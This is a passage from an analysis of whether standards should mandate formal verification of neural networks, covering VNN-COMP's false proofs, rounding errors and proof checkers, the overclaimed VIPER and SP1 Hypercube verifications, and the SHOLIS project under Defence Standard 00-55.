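A mandate might direct money towards the networks and properties that products need. VNN-COMP's results can't show whether it would, because there is no comparable decade with a mandate. They show that the tools could improve a great deal without one, but not that they improved in the direction safety engineers would have chosen. The British military's Defence Standard 00-55, which did require proof, is a closer test.

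### False proofs

Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty in the 2026 main ranking. Agate received 955, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, nnenum received 58, and the winner received one.

An invalid counterexample does little harm, since anyone can detect it by running the network once. A false proof is more dangerous, and the competition is worse at catching it. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample and accept the proof if the counterexample is invalid. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points.

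A tool can also report a property as proved without proving it. SobolBox tests a large sample of inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports the property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received credit for 204 of them, two penalties, and perfect scores on two benchmarks. A standard that accepted any result from a tool that takes part in VNN-COMP would accept this kind of testing as formal verification.

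The result on the transformer benchmark is more worrying. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties, but a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks. ACT is not usually that strong. On the photographs with 100 classes, it proved 35 properties while the winner proved 127, and it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Nobody has refuted its answers about the transformers, and they may be right.

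An earlier case gives reason to doubt them, though. In 2023 the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for every question in this benchmark. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no counterexample existed when one should have. A rival team discovered the error. The scores alone were unlikely to reveal it, because the benchmark's designers had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples.

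Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They ran strong attacks and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases is wrong, whether or not another tool can show the error.

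| Verifier | False proofs | Planted counterexamples tested |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on settings | 206 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on settings | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The other 20 questions involve transformers, which the last two verifiers did not support. The older version of Marabou made 19 of its errors on these questions. The verifiers produced no false proofs for most of the networks, so they are not generally unreliable, but a single unusual layer can make them fail.

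All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across the image and replace the values in it with their average. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases.

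An auditor who used NeuralSAT to confirm a result from α,β-CROWN on one of these networks would have found that the two tools agreed on a false proof, even though they come from different universities. At least four of the thirteen tools in 2026 share another component, Gurobi. Agreement between two tools is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems unless somebody checks what they have in common.

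The organisers have since added a benchmark of this kind to the competition. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and the winner received its only penalty there.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

A verifier without bugs can still give a wrong answer about the product, because most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the common 32-bit floating-point format. Numbers of this size are 8 apart in that format, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 before subtracting.

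If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets the right answer, 1. So the result depends on the order of the steps as well as on the number format. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order from an ordinary processor. A new version of the software may change the order again. Two devices running the same network with identical weights can therefore produce slightly different scores for the same image.

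The differences are usually tiny, and they matter only where two classes have nearly the same score or an output is close to its limit. But verification leads people to these cases. A manufacturer that looks for the largest domain on which it can prove a property will expand the domain until the property barely holds, and there a small error can reverse the answer. Someone can also deliberately build a network to mislead a verifier, so a purchaser can't assume that such errors are always accidental.

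The organisers of VNN-COMP have had to change their rules because of rounding. In earlier editions they accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed a condition. Ladner and colleagues point out that under this rule a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet its condition exactly, and the organisers ran the network in one fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. A tool still received its points if the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise other tools' proofs.

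Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the borderline cases reproducible but doesn't give them an answer that holds on every machine. That is acceptable for a competition, but a manufacturer has to know which answer holds on the machine it sells.

Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't make that claim for graphics processors, on which they also run it, as they did in the 2026 competition. A manufacturer could therefore choose a tool with a reputation for handling rounding correctly and run it on processors that the claim doesn't cover.

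### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its proofs checkable, as counterexamples already are, by writing down the steps for a second, much simpler program to confirm.

For the toy network on the domain from 0 to 2, the record would contain the split at x = 1 from the proof worked by hand, along with the formula for y and the resulting bound in each part. The checker confirms that the two parts cover the domain, that the formula for y is right in each, and that the inequalities add up. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the dividing point, and most of a verifier's complicated code is for that search. The checker can also use exact fractions, so that a false proof caused by rounding in the verifier can't pass.

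This would have caught the average-pooling bug if the checker had its own correct description of the layer. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such records in VNN-COMP a longer-term goal. But Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't check the answers of most other tools. The records can also be very long, because every case the verifier splits off needs its own entry.

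A checked proof also applies only to the network the checker received. If that network uses exact arithmetic and the product rounds its numbers, the checker removes the risk of a faulty verifier, but the proof may still not hold for the product.

### A certifier with verified code

Another remedy is to prove that the tool's own code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for a program that certifies local robustness. Like the score-limiting method of Hu and colleagues, the program divides the winning class's lead by a limit on how fast that lead can change.

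Tobler and colleagues first examined an earlier certifier of this type, by Leino and colleagues, and found several serious flaws. One bug made the program underestimate how fast scores could change in networks with small weights. For one network, the program certified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 handwritten digits as correctly classified and robust to changes of 1.58 in the ℓ2 norm. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of those certified digits.

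Another bug made the certifier approve, at any radius, any answer in which all classes had the same score, although a tie is the least robust answer possible. Rounding caused a third problem by reducing the calculated rate of change to 0 when the weights were very small, as if nothing could alter the network's answer.

The method itself was also unsound. It estimated each layer's effect by a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the rate of change too low and the radius too large. A written proof of the underlying theorem would not reveal these problems, because the theorem assumes the program has the right value.

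The new certifier uses a slower procedure that never underestimates, and it calculates with exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. But the certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks, which excludes the convolutional networks and transformers in most vision products. They applied it to classifiers for digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Even if it can process larger networks, its results for them may be weak because it multiplies the limits of all the layers. If each of ten layers has a limit that is 20 per cent too high, the product is about six times too high and the certified radius is about six times too small.

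They also concede that some floating-point issues remain. Their definition of robustness applies to a network that computes exactly, but the scores in a real product would normally come from one that rounds.

Extending this approach to the leading verifiers would take a lot of work. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, and they chose their method partly because most verifiers of local robustness are too complicated to prove correct. Simple checkers seem a more realistic goal, since one checker could work with many verifiers, and those verifiers could keep changing.

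### The property meant and the property checked

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that researchers have worked on algorithms and neglected the languages used to describe networks and properties. The verifier works only from the file an engineer writes, so it cannot check whether that file expresses what the engineer intended.

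VNN-LIB, the usual format for properties, had no formal definition of which statements were allowed or what they meant. ONNX, the usual format for networks, had similar gaps. Its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence without a formula. Two tools could therefore interpret the same file differently, and nobody could prove that either interpretation was correct.

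The original format also made mistakes easy. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics could run to a couple of thousand lines, and users had to write the *opposite* of what they wanted to prove. With ten classes, the opposite of "the correct class has the highest score" is "at least one of the other nine scores is at least as high". If someone writes "all nine" by mistake, a verifier working correctly will look for an input on which every wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, probably find none, and report a proof, even though the network may still be easy to fool.

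Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities an engineer cares about and the numbers that enter the network. Suppose a property is meant to cover obstacles up to 50 metres away, and the product divides each distance by 100 before passing it to the network. If whoever writes the property divides by 200 instead, the proof covers obstacles only up to 25 metres away. A checker that starts from the VNN-LIB file cannot detect this error, because it was made before the file was created.

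Two experimental languages address parts of the problem. CAISAR lets a user write one specification for several verifiers and connect it to a set of test images. Vehicle can check that the dimensions match before verification starts and connect a proof about the network to a proof about the larger system.

The standard format has improved since then. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types and can describe properties of several networks at once. Every benchmark in that year's main ranking came with a version in the new format, which is quick progress without a mandate. When Cordeiro and colleagues wrote, a working group on safety-related systems still had the task of defining ONNX.

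### What a clause would have to specify

A clause that said only "the manufacturer shall prove the property with a sound verifier" would not prevent most of these errors. ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls for a precise criterion and domain, but even when a manufacturer supplies both, the proven property can still fail on the device.

The clause should require a result about the network as the product calculates it, including rounding. The manufacturer could use a verifier that models rounding, or it could prove a slightly stronger property of the exact network. For example, if its engineers prove that rounding never changes any score by more than 0.001 in the domain, and that the correct class always leads by more than 0.002 in exact arithmetic, then the correct class will still lead on the device. They have to prove the 0.001 bound too, because measuring it on a sample of inputs would leave the other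 inputs unchecked. If the device stores its weights in 8 bits, the verifier should receive the 8-bit weights.

The clause should require the manufacturer to name the processor and software version on which the network runs. The proof would then cover only that combination, unless the allowance for rounding holds for every order of calculation. If the chip or software changed, the manufacturer would have to confirm that the allowance still applies, which is much less work than repeating the whole proof.

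Independent checking needs the most detail. If the verifier can write out its proof, an assessor should check it with a program that shares no code with the verifier. If it can't, the assessor should use a second verifier and compare the libraries and solvers that each one depends on. The assessor should also test the verifier on networks with planted counterexamples and the same types of layer as the product. Zhou and colleagues' results show why the layer types should match, since a test without average pooling would have missed the bug in auto_LiRPA. Someone other than the property file's author should check the file, including its units, against the written requirement.

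These conditions would work in either a mandate or a conditional requirement, but at present they fit a conditional requirement better. Few verifiers can produce a record for an independent checker, so a mandate that required one would leave many manufacturers with hardly any tools to choose from. If the mandate didn't require a record, manufacturers would have to rely on programs whose mistakes have sometimes been found only because a competitor looked for them.

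## VIPER and SP1 Hypercube: products announced as formally verified

A buyer rarely sees the files and settings that determine what a proof covers, and usually has to rely on a brief statement from the seller. VIPER was a British military microprocessor of the 1980s, and SP1 Hypercube is a recent system for proving that a program ran correctly. Neither contains a neural network, but both were announced as formally verified, and specialists who later compared the announcements with the proofs found that the announcements overstated what had been proved.

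### Four descriptions of one chip

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory. They meant it for equipment whose failure could kill people, and kept it simple. It had few instructions and stopped when it detected an error. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), an official advisory council suggested in 1986 that mathematical proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

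RSRE described VIPER at four levels:

1. The instruction set gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers that a programmer can see.
2. The major-state machine breaks each instruction into a sequence of steps, such as fetching the instruction and reading the memory.
3. The block model shows the main units, such as the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
4. The gate-level design lists the individual logic circuits, in enough detail for a manufacturer to make the chip.

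If each description correctly implements the one above it, the gates carry out the instruction set. RSRE did some of the checking itself and hired Avra Cohn of Cambridge University to prove the upper steps with HOL, a program that helps a user build a proof and checks every inference. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed all this work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

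| Step | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set to major-state machine | Cullyer's proof by hand, then Cohn's in HOL | Errors in the description invalidated the hand proof; Cohn completed hers on a corrected version |
| Instruction set to block model | Cohn's analysis in HOL | Cohn derived the block model's behaviour but did not prove that it matches the instruction set |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns cover every case |
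| Gates to physical chip | Testing | Outside the reach of proof |

The first step shows why it helps to have a machine check a proof. Cullyer's proof took three weeks, while Cohn's machine-checked one took six months and more than a million inferences. But Cohn found that the major-state machine tested the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. The completed proof still established little about VIPER's calculations, because both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit and the proof would have succeeded whatever that unit computed.

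The block model does describe the arithmetic. Cohn worked out what it does for every type of instruction, which took more than 7 million inferences. Comparing the results with the instruction set would have taken much more work, and HOL lacked a library of facts about bit strings. For addition, one description produces a 34-bit sum and the other a 33-bit sum, and both cut it to 32 bits. The answers are fairly obviously the same, but in other cases the match was much less clear. The designers informally reviewed her results and found no obvious errors.

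RSRE checked the gates with a method called intelligent exhaustion, which reduces the number of tests by leaving some inputs undetermined. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test covers two cases. The method found design errors that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But it works poorly for addition. Checking the carry from an adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns for n bits, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

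Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified and that claims that it had been were "unfounded". Their employer was developing its own verified processor, and their review compares VIPER unfavourably with that processor throughout. But Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of their draft, and Cohn had already reached a similar conclusion. In a foreword to the review, Kershaw reports that RSRE repeated the low-level check in 1989 with a better tool and confirmed a newer version of the chip, except for some comparison circuits. He also accepts that parts of the upper proof were incomplete.

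### Cohn's warning about the word "verified"

Even a complete chain of proofs would only have linked one description to another. Cohn points out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the designers' intentions are in their heads and the chip is a physical object, and that nobody can prove anything about either. Someone can write a formal description of each, but no proof can show that either description is accurate.

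The errors Cohn found in VIPER's descriptions illustrate this. None of them appeared in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents. The chips were already in production when she began her first proof, and companies were advertising them when she began the second. So correcting the descriptions did not correct the chips, which could also have had errors that the descriptions lacked. Cohn also made a mistake herself. She had to turn a partly pictorial block model into logic, and at first she swapped the names of two lines. The faulty version gave plausible results, and she noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

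The highest-level description also left out resetting the chip from outside and stopping when the memory fails to respond. Both matter for safety, and stopping on errors was one of VIPER's main safety features. Brock and Hunt add that the description never defined signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program adds signed integers correctly.

Cohn guessed that a chip verified only at an abstract level and under ideal conditions was not yet significantly safer than any other for very hazardous uses. She said she was no expert on reliability, but her reasons are good. Accidents also depend on mechanical parts, staff training and communication, which the proofs did not cover.

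The gap between what was verified and what is in the product is somewhat easier to close for neural networks. An assessor can check that the product's weights exactly match those in the verified file, though the processor still has to run them correctly. But the gap between the verified property and what people want is often wider for a network, especially one that interprets images.

### The advertisements and the lawsuit

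RSRE began its account of the project, written at the end of 1986, by saying that the team had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification". Further on, it made clear that part of the chain was still under construction. Charter Technologies, a small company that licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry, left out that qualification. Its 1987 brochure offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and the same words appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE in 1988. The press went further, with *The Times* calling VIPER "capable of being proved mathematically free of design faults", *New Scientist* "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* "failsafe".

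Cohn allowed that talk of verifying "the chip" might just be imprecise. But another advertisement claimed a proof for the gate-level design, and she wrote that, depending on the meaning of "proven", one could call this false. Although she was the most careful about such claims, the main title of her own first report, *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, would have misled a reader who didn't see the subtitle, "The First Level", which gave the limit.

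The first complaint came from Teknis, an Australian company that was using VIPER in a control system for railway crossings. In 1990 it threatened to sue both the Ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip* (1990). In January 1991 Charter itself took the Ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof, which Charter had passed on to buyers, was a misrepresentation. The Ministry contested the case vigorously, and Charter went into liquidation before the court could hear it, so no judge ever ruled on whether VIPER had been proved correct.

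While the case was pending, the Ministry issued a software standard that favoured formal proof for the most critical applications. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the Ministry told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved in a formal sense, and that nobody had found an error in the design. It said VIPER was still the best processor available for safety-critical use, but that it was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system at the time. Three years earlier, a minister had expected critical defence equipment to include VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

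MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the controversy a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof", since most published mathematics is not fully formal either. VIPER would do better by a looser standard, since Kershaw says in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's review that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips made the team confident in the implementation. But Cullyer's hand proof would fail even a looser standard, because it was about a faulty description.

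The lawsuit is weaker evidence of false assurance than it looks. MacKenzie attributes VIPER's poor sales to reasons unrelated to the proof: the chip was too simple and slow for many uses, customers preferred chips whose faults they already knew, and government policy prevented the Ministry from requiring its use. By the time of the lawsuit, only one defence project and the Australian crossings had adopted it. Charter lost money, but there is no report of an accident, or of an engineer skipping a test because of the proof. The case shows that a claim can lose its qualifications within about a year, and that a business can invest on the basis of the unqualified version.

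### SP1 Hypercube and its 62 instructions

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a cryptographic receipt that anyone can use to check that the program ran correctly, without running it again. Specialists call this receipt a proof, but it is separate from the mathematical proofs about SP1 itself. Such systems interest the developers of Ethereum, a financial network on which a receipt for an incorrect calculation could be very costly.

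SP1's "chips" are tables, not hardware. Each row records the execution of one instruction, and each table comes with equations that the numbers in a row must satisfy. On 9 October 2025 Succinct announced that it and Nethermind, a security company, had worked together to "formally verify the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips". RV-64 is the 64-bit version of RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. The announcement listed 62 verified instructions and ended with a list of assumptions, including that the chips exchange information correctly and that the memory behaves consistently. The proofs therefore covered individual instructions, and the correct execution of whole programs depended on the assumptions.

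*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), published by the Ethereum Foundation, compares the announcement with the proof files. The bug concerns an instruction that makes a program jump to a calculated address. If that address is odd, RISC-V requires the processor to subtract 1 before jumping, but SP1 left this step out. For an address of 1,001, the program should continue at 1,000. SP1 instead checked whether 1,001 was a multiple of 4 and, because it is not, could not produce a receipt.

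The theorem about this instruction assumed that the address was already a multiple of 4 before the correction, so it was true but did not cover the cases that SP1 got wrong. According to a comment in the file, a newer version of SP1 would make this assumption provable. But removing the assumption would probably not have exposed the bug. The theorems show only that SP1's equations never accept a wrong step, which is also true of a system that rejects every step. Gunton therefore says that the announcement should have claimed "soundness", not "correctness".

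The bug made SP1 reject valid programs, so it could not have produced a false receipt, though someone might have used it to disrupt the service. Compilers rarely generate such jumps, so the practical effect may have been small. RISC-V's free official tests revealed the bug. SP1 failed only two of 64, and the other failure involved an instruction it had never supported. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

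Alex Hicks then had an AI agent check whether each theorem's goal and assumptions made sense. Its findings and the jump problem reduced the number of instructions with complete and correct proofs from 62 to 51.

| Group | Claimed | Complete and correct | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | 1 theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | 1 theorem excluded valid inputs; 2 instructions had no theorem |
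| Memory | 11 | 4 | 6 proofs were unfinished, 4 of them with the wrong specification; 1 instruction had no theorem |

The contradictory theorem came from a copying error. It assumed that the same number in a row was both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy that assumption, so any conclusion about such rows can be proved. Similarly, for the toy network of the first section, one can prove that y is below −100 for every x that is both less than 1 and greater than 2. The proof-checking program, Lean, was right to accept the theorem, since it cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant. The instruction itself turned out to work correctly.

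The four wrong specifications are for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory. Their theorems compared these instructions with one that loads a single byte, so completing the proofs would not have shown that the instructions were correct.

Nine of the eleven gaps were missing theorems or proofs that the files marked as unfinished. Anyone could have found those by searching the files, without understanding the mathematics. Who wrote the proofs may also have mattered. Nethermind had a contract to prove only the arithmetic and logic group, and ten of the eleven gaps were in the other two groups, which Succinct took on. Those instructions may simply have been harder. Either way, a standard that relied on a manufacturer's own count of its proofs would have accepted the count of 62.

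### Who knew the limits

| | VIPER | SP1 Hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the limits | Cohn and the designers knew the main ones | The provers knew the assumptions, but apparently not the copying error or the wrong specifications |
| Where they wrote them | Research reports and later pages of a technical paper | The end of the announcement and comments in the proof files |
| What a buyer saw first | "A proof that the chip conforms to it" | "The correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips" |

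The two cases call for different remedies. Most of VIPER's limits were in print by 1989, so requiring sellers to repeat them next to the claim would have solved most of the problem. Succinct was more open with buyers than Charter and put its main assumptions in the announcement. But a company can't disclose an error it doesn't know about, so the count of 62 needed an independent check.

Both checks were possible because most of the material was public. RSRE had put VIPER's design in the public domain, although the manufacturers kept their gate-level files secret. Anyone can download SP1's proofs. A company that sells a neural network will often keep its weights and proofs confidential, and then only an assessor with access to them could make a similar comparison.

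### What an honest claim states

Cohn wanted anyone who calls a product "verified" to say which features the proof leaves out, how detailed the verified description is, and what it assumes about normal operation. Gunton's complaints about SP1 lead to much the same list, plus the exact versions of the product and the specification. The table gives these five items for both products.

| Item | VIPER in 1989 | SP1 Hypercube in October 2025 |
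|---|---|---|
| Property | The major-state machine has the same effect as the instruction set | Every step that the equations accept has the result that RISC-V requires |
| Domain | All instructions, without resets or memory time-outs | 51 instructions, one step at a time |
| Model | The corrected major-state machine, not the gates | Equations extracted from SP1; Succinct did not say from which version |
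| Assumptions | The arithmetic unit does what the instruction set requires | The chips exchange information correctly, memory is consistent, and SP1's optional memory protection is off |
| Unproved parts | The match between the instruction set, the block model and the gates | The other 11 instructions, whole programs, and SP1's ability to accept every correct run |

The seller of the CIFAR-10 image classifier with 64.1 per cent certified accuracy could make a quite short claim: "For 6,410 of 10,000 test photographs, this version of the network gives the right label and keeps it if each colour value changes by up to two steps. We assumed exact arithmetic. We have proved nothing about the other photographs, new photographs or the camera." A seller would probably need a rule to make them write this, because it is much less attractive than "formally verified".

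The statement also has to appear wherever the word "verified" does. Cohn noticed that assumptions always appear in the formal theorem but get lost in advertisements and other informal summaries. It is unclear how much the five items would help a buyer who isn't an engineer, since some people misread certificates and labels even when these are explained. But the items would at least let the buyer's engineers ask the right questions.

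Gunton also recommends that developers aim for a few theorems about the whole system, because it is hard to work out what dozens of small ones add up to. They should also let others rebuild the proofs from the original files, and repeat the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. Before announcing anything, they should have the claims tested and reviewed by someone new to the project and by an AI. For SP1, this review would have taken little work compared with writing the proofs.

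### Failures of communication

Supporters of formal verification can reply that Charter and Succinct described good work badly, and that the proofs had value. Much of this is true. Brock and Hunt, who rejected the claim of proof, still admired the project and thought the team had specified VIPER more thoroughly than ordinary engineers would have. Nobody had found a fault in the design by the time of the lawsuit. The 51 correct theorems about SP1 rule out a dangerous kind of error in those instructions, as long as their assumptions hold. Once someone corrects the contradictory theorem, rechecking it will also reveal any later change that breaks the instruction.

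The VIPER project also offers some evidence that proof need not draw effort away from other safety work. Kershaw says the team put almost as much effort into guarding against physical breakdown as into the correctness of the design. RSRE also paid for a second, independent gate-level design in case the manufacturing software was faulty. But RSRE was a research laboratory that chose to do proofs, and a manufacturer working under a mandate and a deadline might not take as much care.

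Poor communication was only part of the problem. Cullyer's hand proof was invalid, and five of SP1's theorems stated the wrong property or were vacuous. A more carefully worded announcement would have repeated these mistakes, because its writers believed the theorems were right.

The reply also matters less for standards than for research. A researcher can judge a proof apart from how it is advertised, but a committee has to consider what manufacturers will do with the proofs it requires. Charter had a reason to shorten the claim because it wanted to sell a chip. A mandate would give every manufacturer it covered the same reason. Even those that had proved only something easy could truthfully advertise that they met a standard requiring formal verification. Any mandate would therefore also need the disclosure rules of a conditional requirement.

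## Defence Standard 00-55: a requirement for formal proof

In April 1991 the UK Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-55, which required formal proof for safety-critical software in military equipment. The standard dealt with ordinary programs, not neural networks, but the engineers on one project that followed it recorded how much effort their proofs took and which faults they found.

### The dispute over the draft

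Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces the standard to work inside the Ministry of Defence in the early 1980s. In April 1989 an MP asked whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory, and the minister replied that consultation on the draft would settle how far it would do so (Hansard, 1989). Later that month another MP asked why the Ministry was writing its own standard when an international one for civilian industry was being developed. The reply was that the Ministry preferred international standards, but no adequate one existed for this kind of software, and work on the civilian standard had started later than work on its own (Hansard, 1989).

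The draft came out in May 1989. It asked for a formal specification and a formal design, with formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) reports that several defence companies tried to persuade the Ministry to withdraw the draft. Critics' main objection was that its requirements were unrealistic with the technology of the time.

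In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) recalls the launch of the interim standard at RSRE, the laboratory that had designed VIPER. He writes that industry representatives queued up to explain that the standard wouldn't work, but suggested no other way to improve software. He suspects that their managers took advice from star programmers whose standing depended on the old methods. His explanation is hard to test, and he had an interest of his own, since he worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which sold tools for formal proof.

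Tierney writes that everyone in Britain who worked on safety-critical software used the standard to air their fears and hopes, and that they argued mostly about the central role it gave to formal methods. The Ministry kept formal methods central in the interim standard.

### What the interim standard required

The standard covered only software. The Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) states in its scope that it "does not deal with the safety of the whole system". A companion, Defence Standard 00-56, covered the hazard analysis that determined which software was safety-critical. The mandate for proof was therefore one part of a wider safety process, which some current proposals for neural networks lack. The mandate also applied to the tools used to develop and test the software if the hazard analysis showed that they were safety-critical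 themselves, and a similar clause today would cover neural network verifiers.

*Industrial Experience with SPARK* (Chapman, 2000) lists the standard's main technical demands and describes the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) as the first system built in an attempt to meet all of them. Praxis wrote the software for SHOLIS, which shows a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current conditions.

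| Requirement | What the SHOLIS team did |
|---|---|
| Formal specification | Wrote about 300 pages in English and Z, a mathematical notation |
| Proof about the specification and design | Wrote about 150 proofs on 500 pages, mostly by hand |
| Proof about the code | Generated about 9,000 statements and proved nearly all of them with software tools |
| Static analysis (examining the code without running it) | Checked which data could affect which results, and estimated the longest running times and greatest memory use |
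| Independent verification and validation | Used a separate team from the same company |

The standard also required testing, and these requirements stretched the technology as the proofs did. *Testing* (Ould, 1991), published a month before the interim version of the standard, compared the testing requirements with what was then possible and presented the result as a challenge to the makers of methods and tools.

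The Ministry did not review any of the proofs it had required. Colleagues of the engineers who wrote the proofs reviewed them, and the separate team at Praxis checked a sample of the Z proofs and found only typographical errors. These checks seem to have been enough for SHOLIS, but a less careful contractor could have met the same requirement with poor proofs.

### How the SHOLIS proofs worked

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) gives the most detailed account of the project. SHOLIS stores the limits for each type of helicopter and each operation, and continually compares them with readings from the ship's sensors. The main safety property is that the system must give a warning if and only if certain readings are outside the limits. The "only if" matters because a false alarm could stop a helicopter from landing when it needs to.

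Most of the Z proofs were about preconditions. A Z specification describes how each operation changes the system's data and states invariants, conditions that must always hold. A precondition proof shows that an operation has a permitted result in every situation where it may be used. Suppose an invariant says that the brightness of a display lies between 0 and 10, and an operation raises it by 1. When the brightness is already 10, the new value would have to be 11 and also at most 10, so the proof fails. The engineers can find this fault before anyone writes code, and they then have to decide what should happen at the limit.

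The team wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. Programmers add annotations that state what each part of the program needs and what it guarantees. A tool then generates verification conditions, statements that, if all proved, show that the code matches its annotations. About 3,100 of the 9,000 conditions concerned the program's functions and safety properties.

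The other 5,900 concerned errors that can stop a program while it runs. For example, if the largest number the computer can store is 32,767 and both A and B are 20,000, then calculating (A+B)/2 causes an error because the sum is too large to store, even though the average is not. The tools had to rule this out for every value that A and B could take. They proved 6,800 of the 9,000 conditions automatically, and engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive program.

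The program had 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, along with 74,000 lines of annotations. The team ruled out run-time errors throughout, but proved the functions of only the safety-critical parts. One procedure needed a guarantee 315 lines long. A complete guarantee for the scheduler, which runs all the other procedures, would have been at least ten times longer, so the team proved only selected properties of it, such as the safety invariants. The programs that controlled the hardware had no formal specification, so the team could only record its assumptions about them.

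### What proof found and what testing found

The whole project took 19 person-years. The table uses figures from *The Value of Verification* (1999), an earlier version of the study by King, Hammond and colleagues. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
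| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

The engineers found the remaining faults while specifying, designing, coding or doing other work. The later version of the study counts 330 faults in all.

Z proof was about ten times as productive as unit testing, which checks each small part of a program separately. The best evidence for its value is an incidental comparison with writing test cases. Two teams had already formally reviewed the Z specification when the proofs began, yet the provers found 50 faults in it. During the same period and with similar effort, the independent team found four while working through the specification systematically to write about 300 pages of test cases.

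King and colleagues sort 32 faults found during the precondition proofs into types. For ten of these faults, the proof would have succeeded, but the engineer noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour or left a value undefined. The provers had to understand every line, while the other readers did not. This fits the supporters' argument that requiring proof forces manufacturers to write precise specifications, and it suggests that part of the benefit comes from the close reading that proof involves.

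The code proofs mostly found run-time errors that could occur only in unlikely circumstances. They also revealed one serious fault, a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. Once the developer understood it, he could put the test installation into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons. Unit testing found other problems, including faults in two small but critical calculations that SPARK's proof tools could not analyse because they could not reason precisely about rounding. Many of the faults that system validation found came from the requirements, or from mistakes in translating them into Z, so a proof that the code matches the Z would not reveal them.

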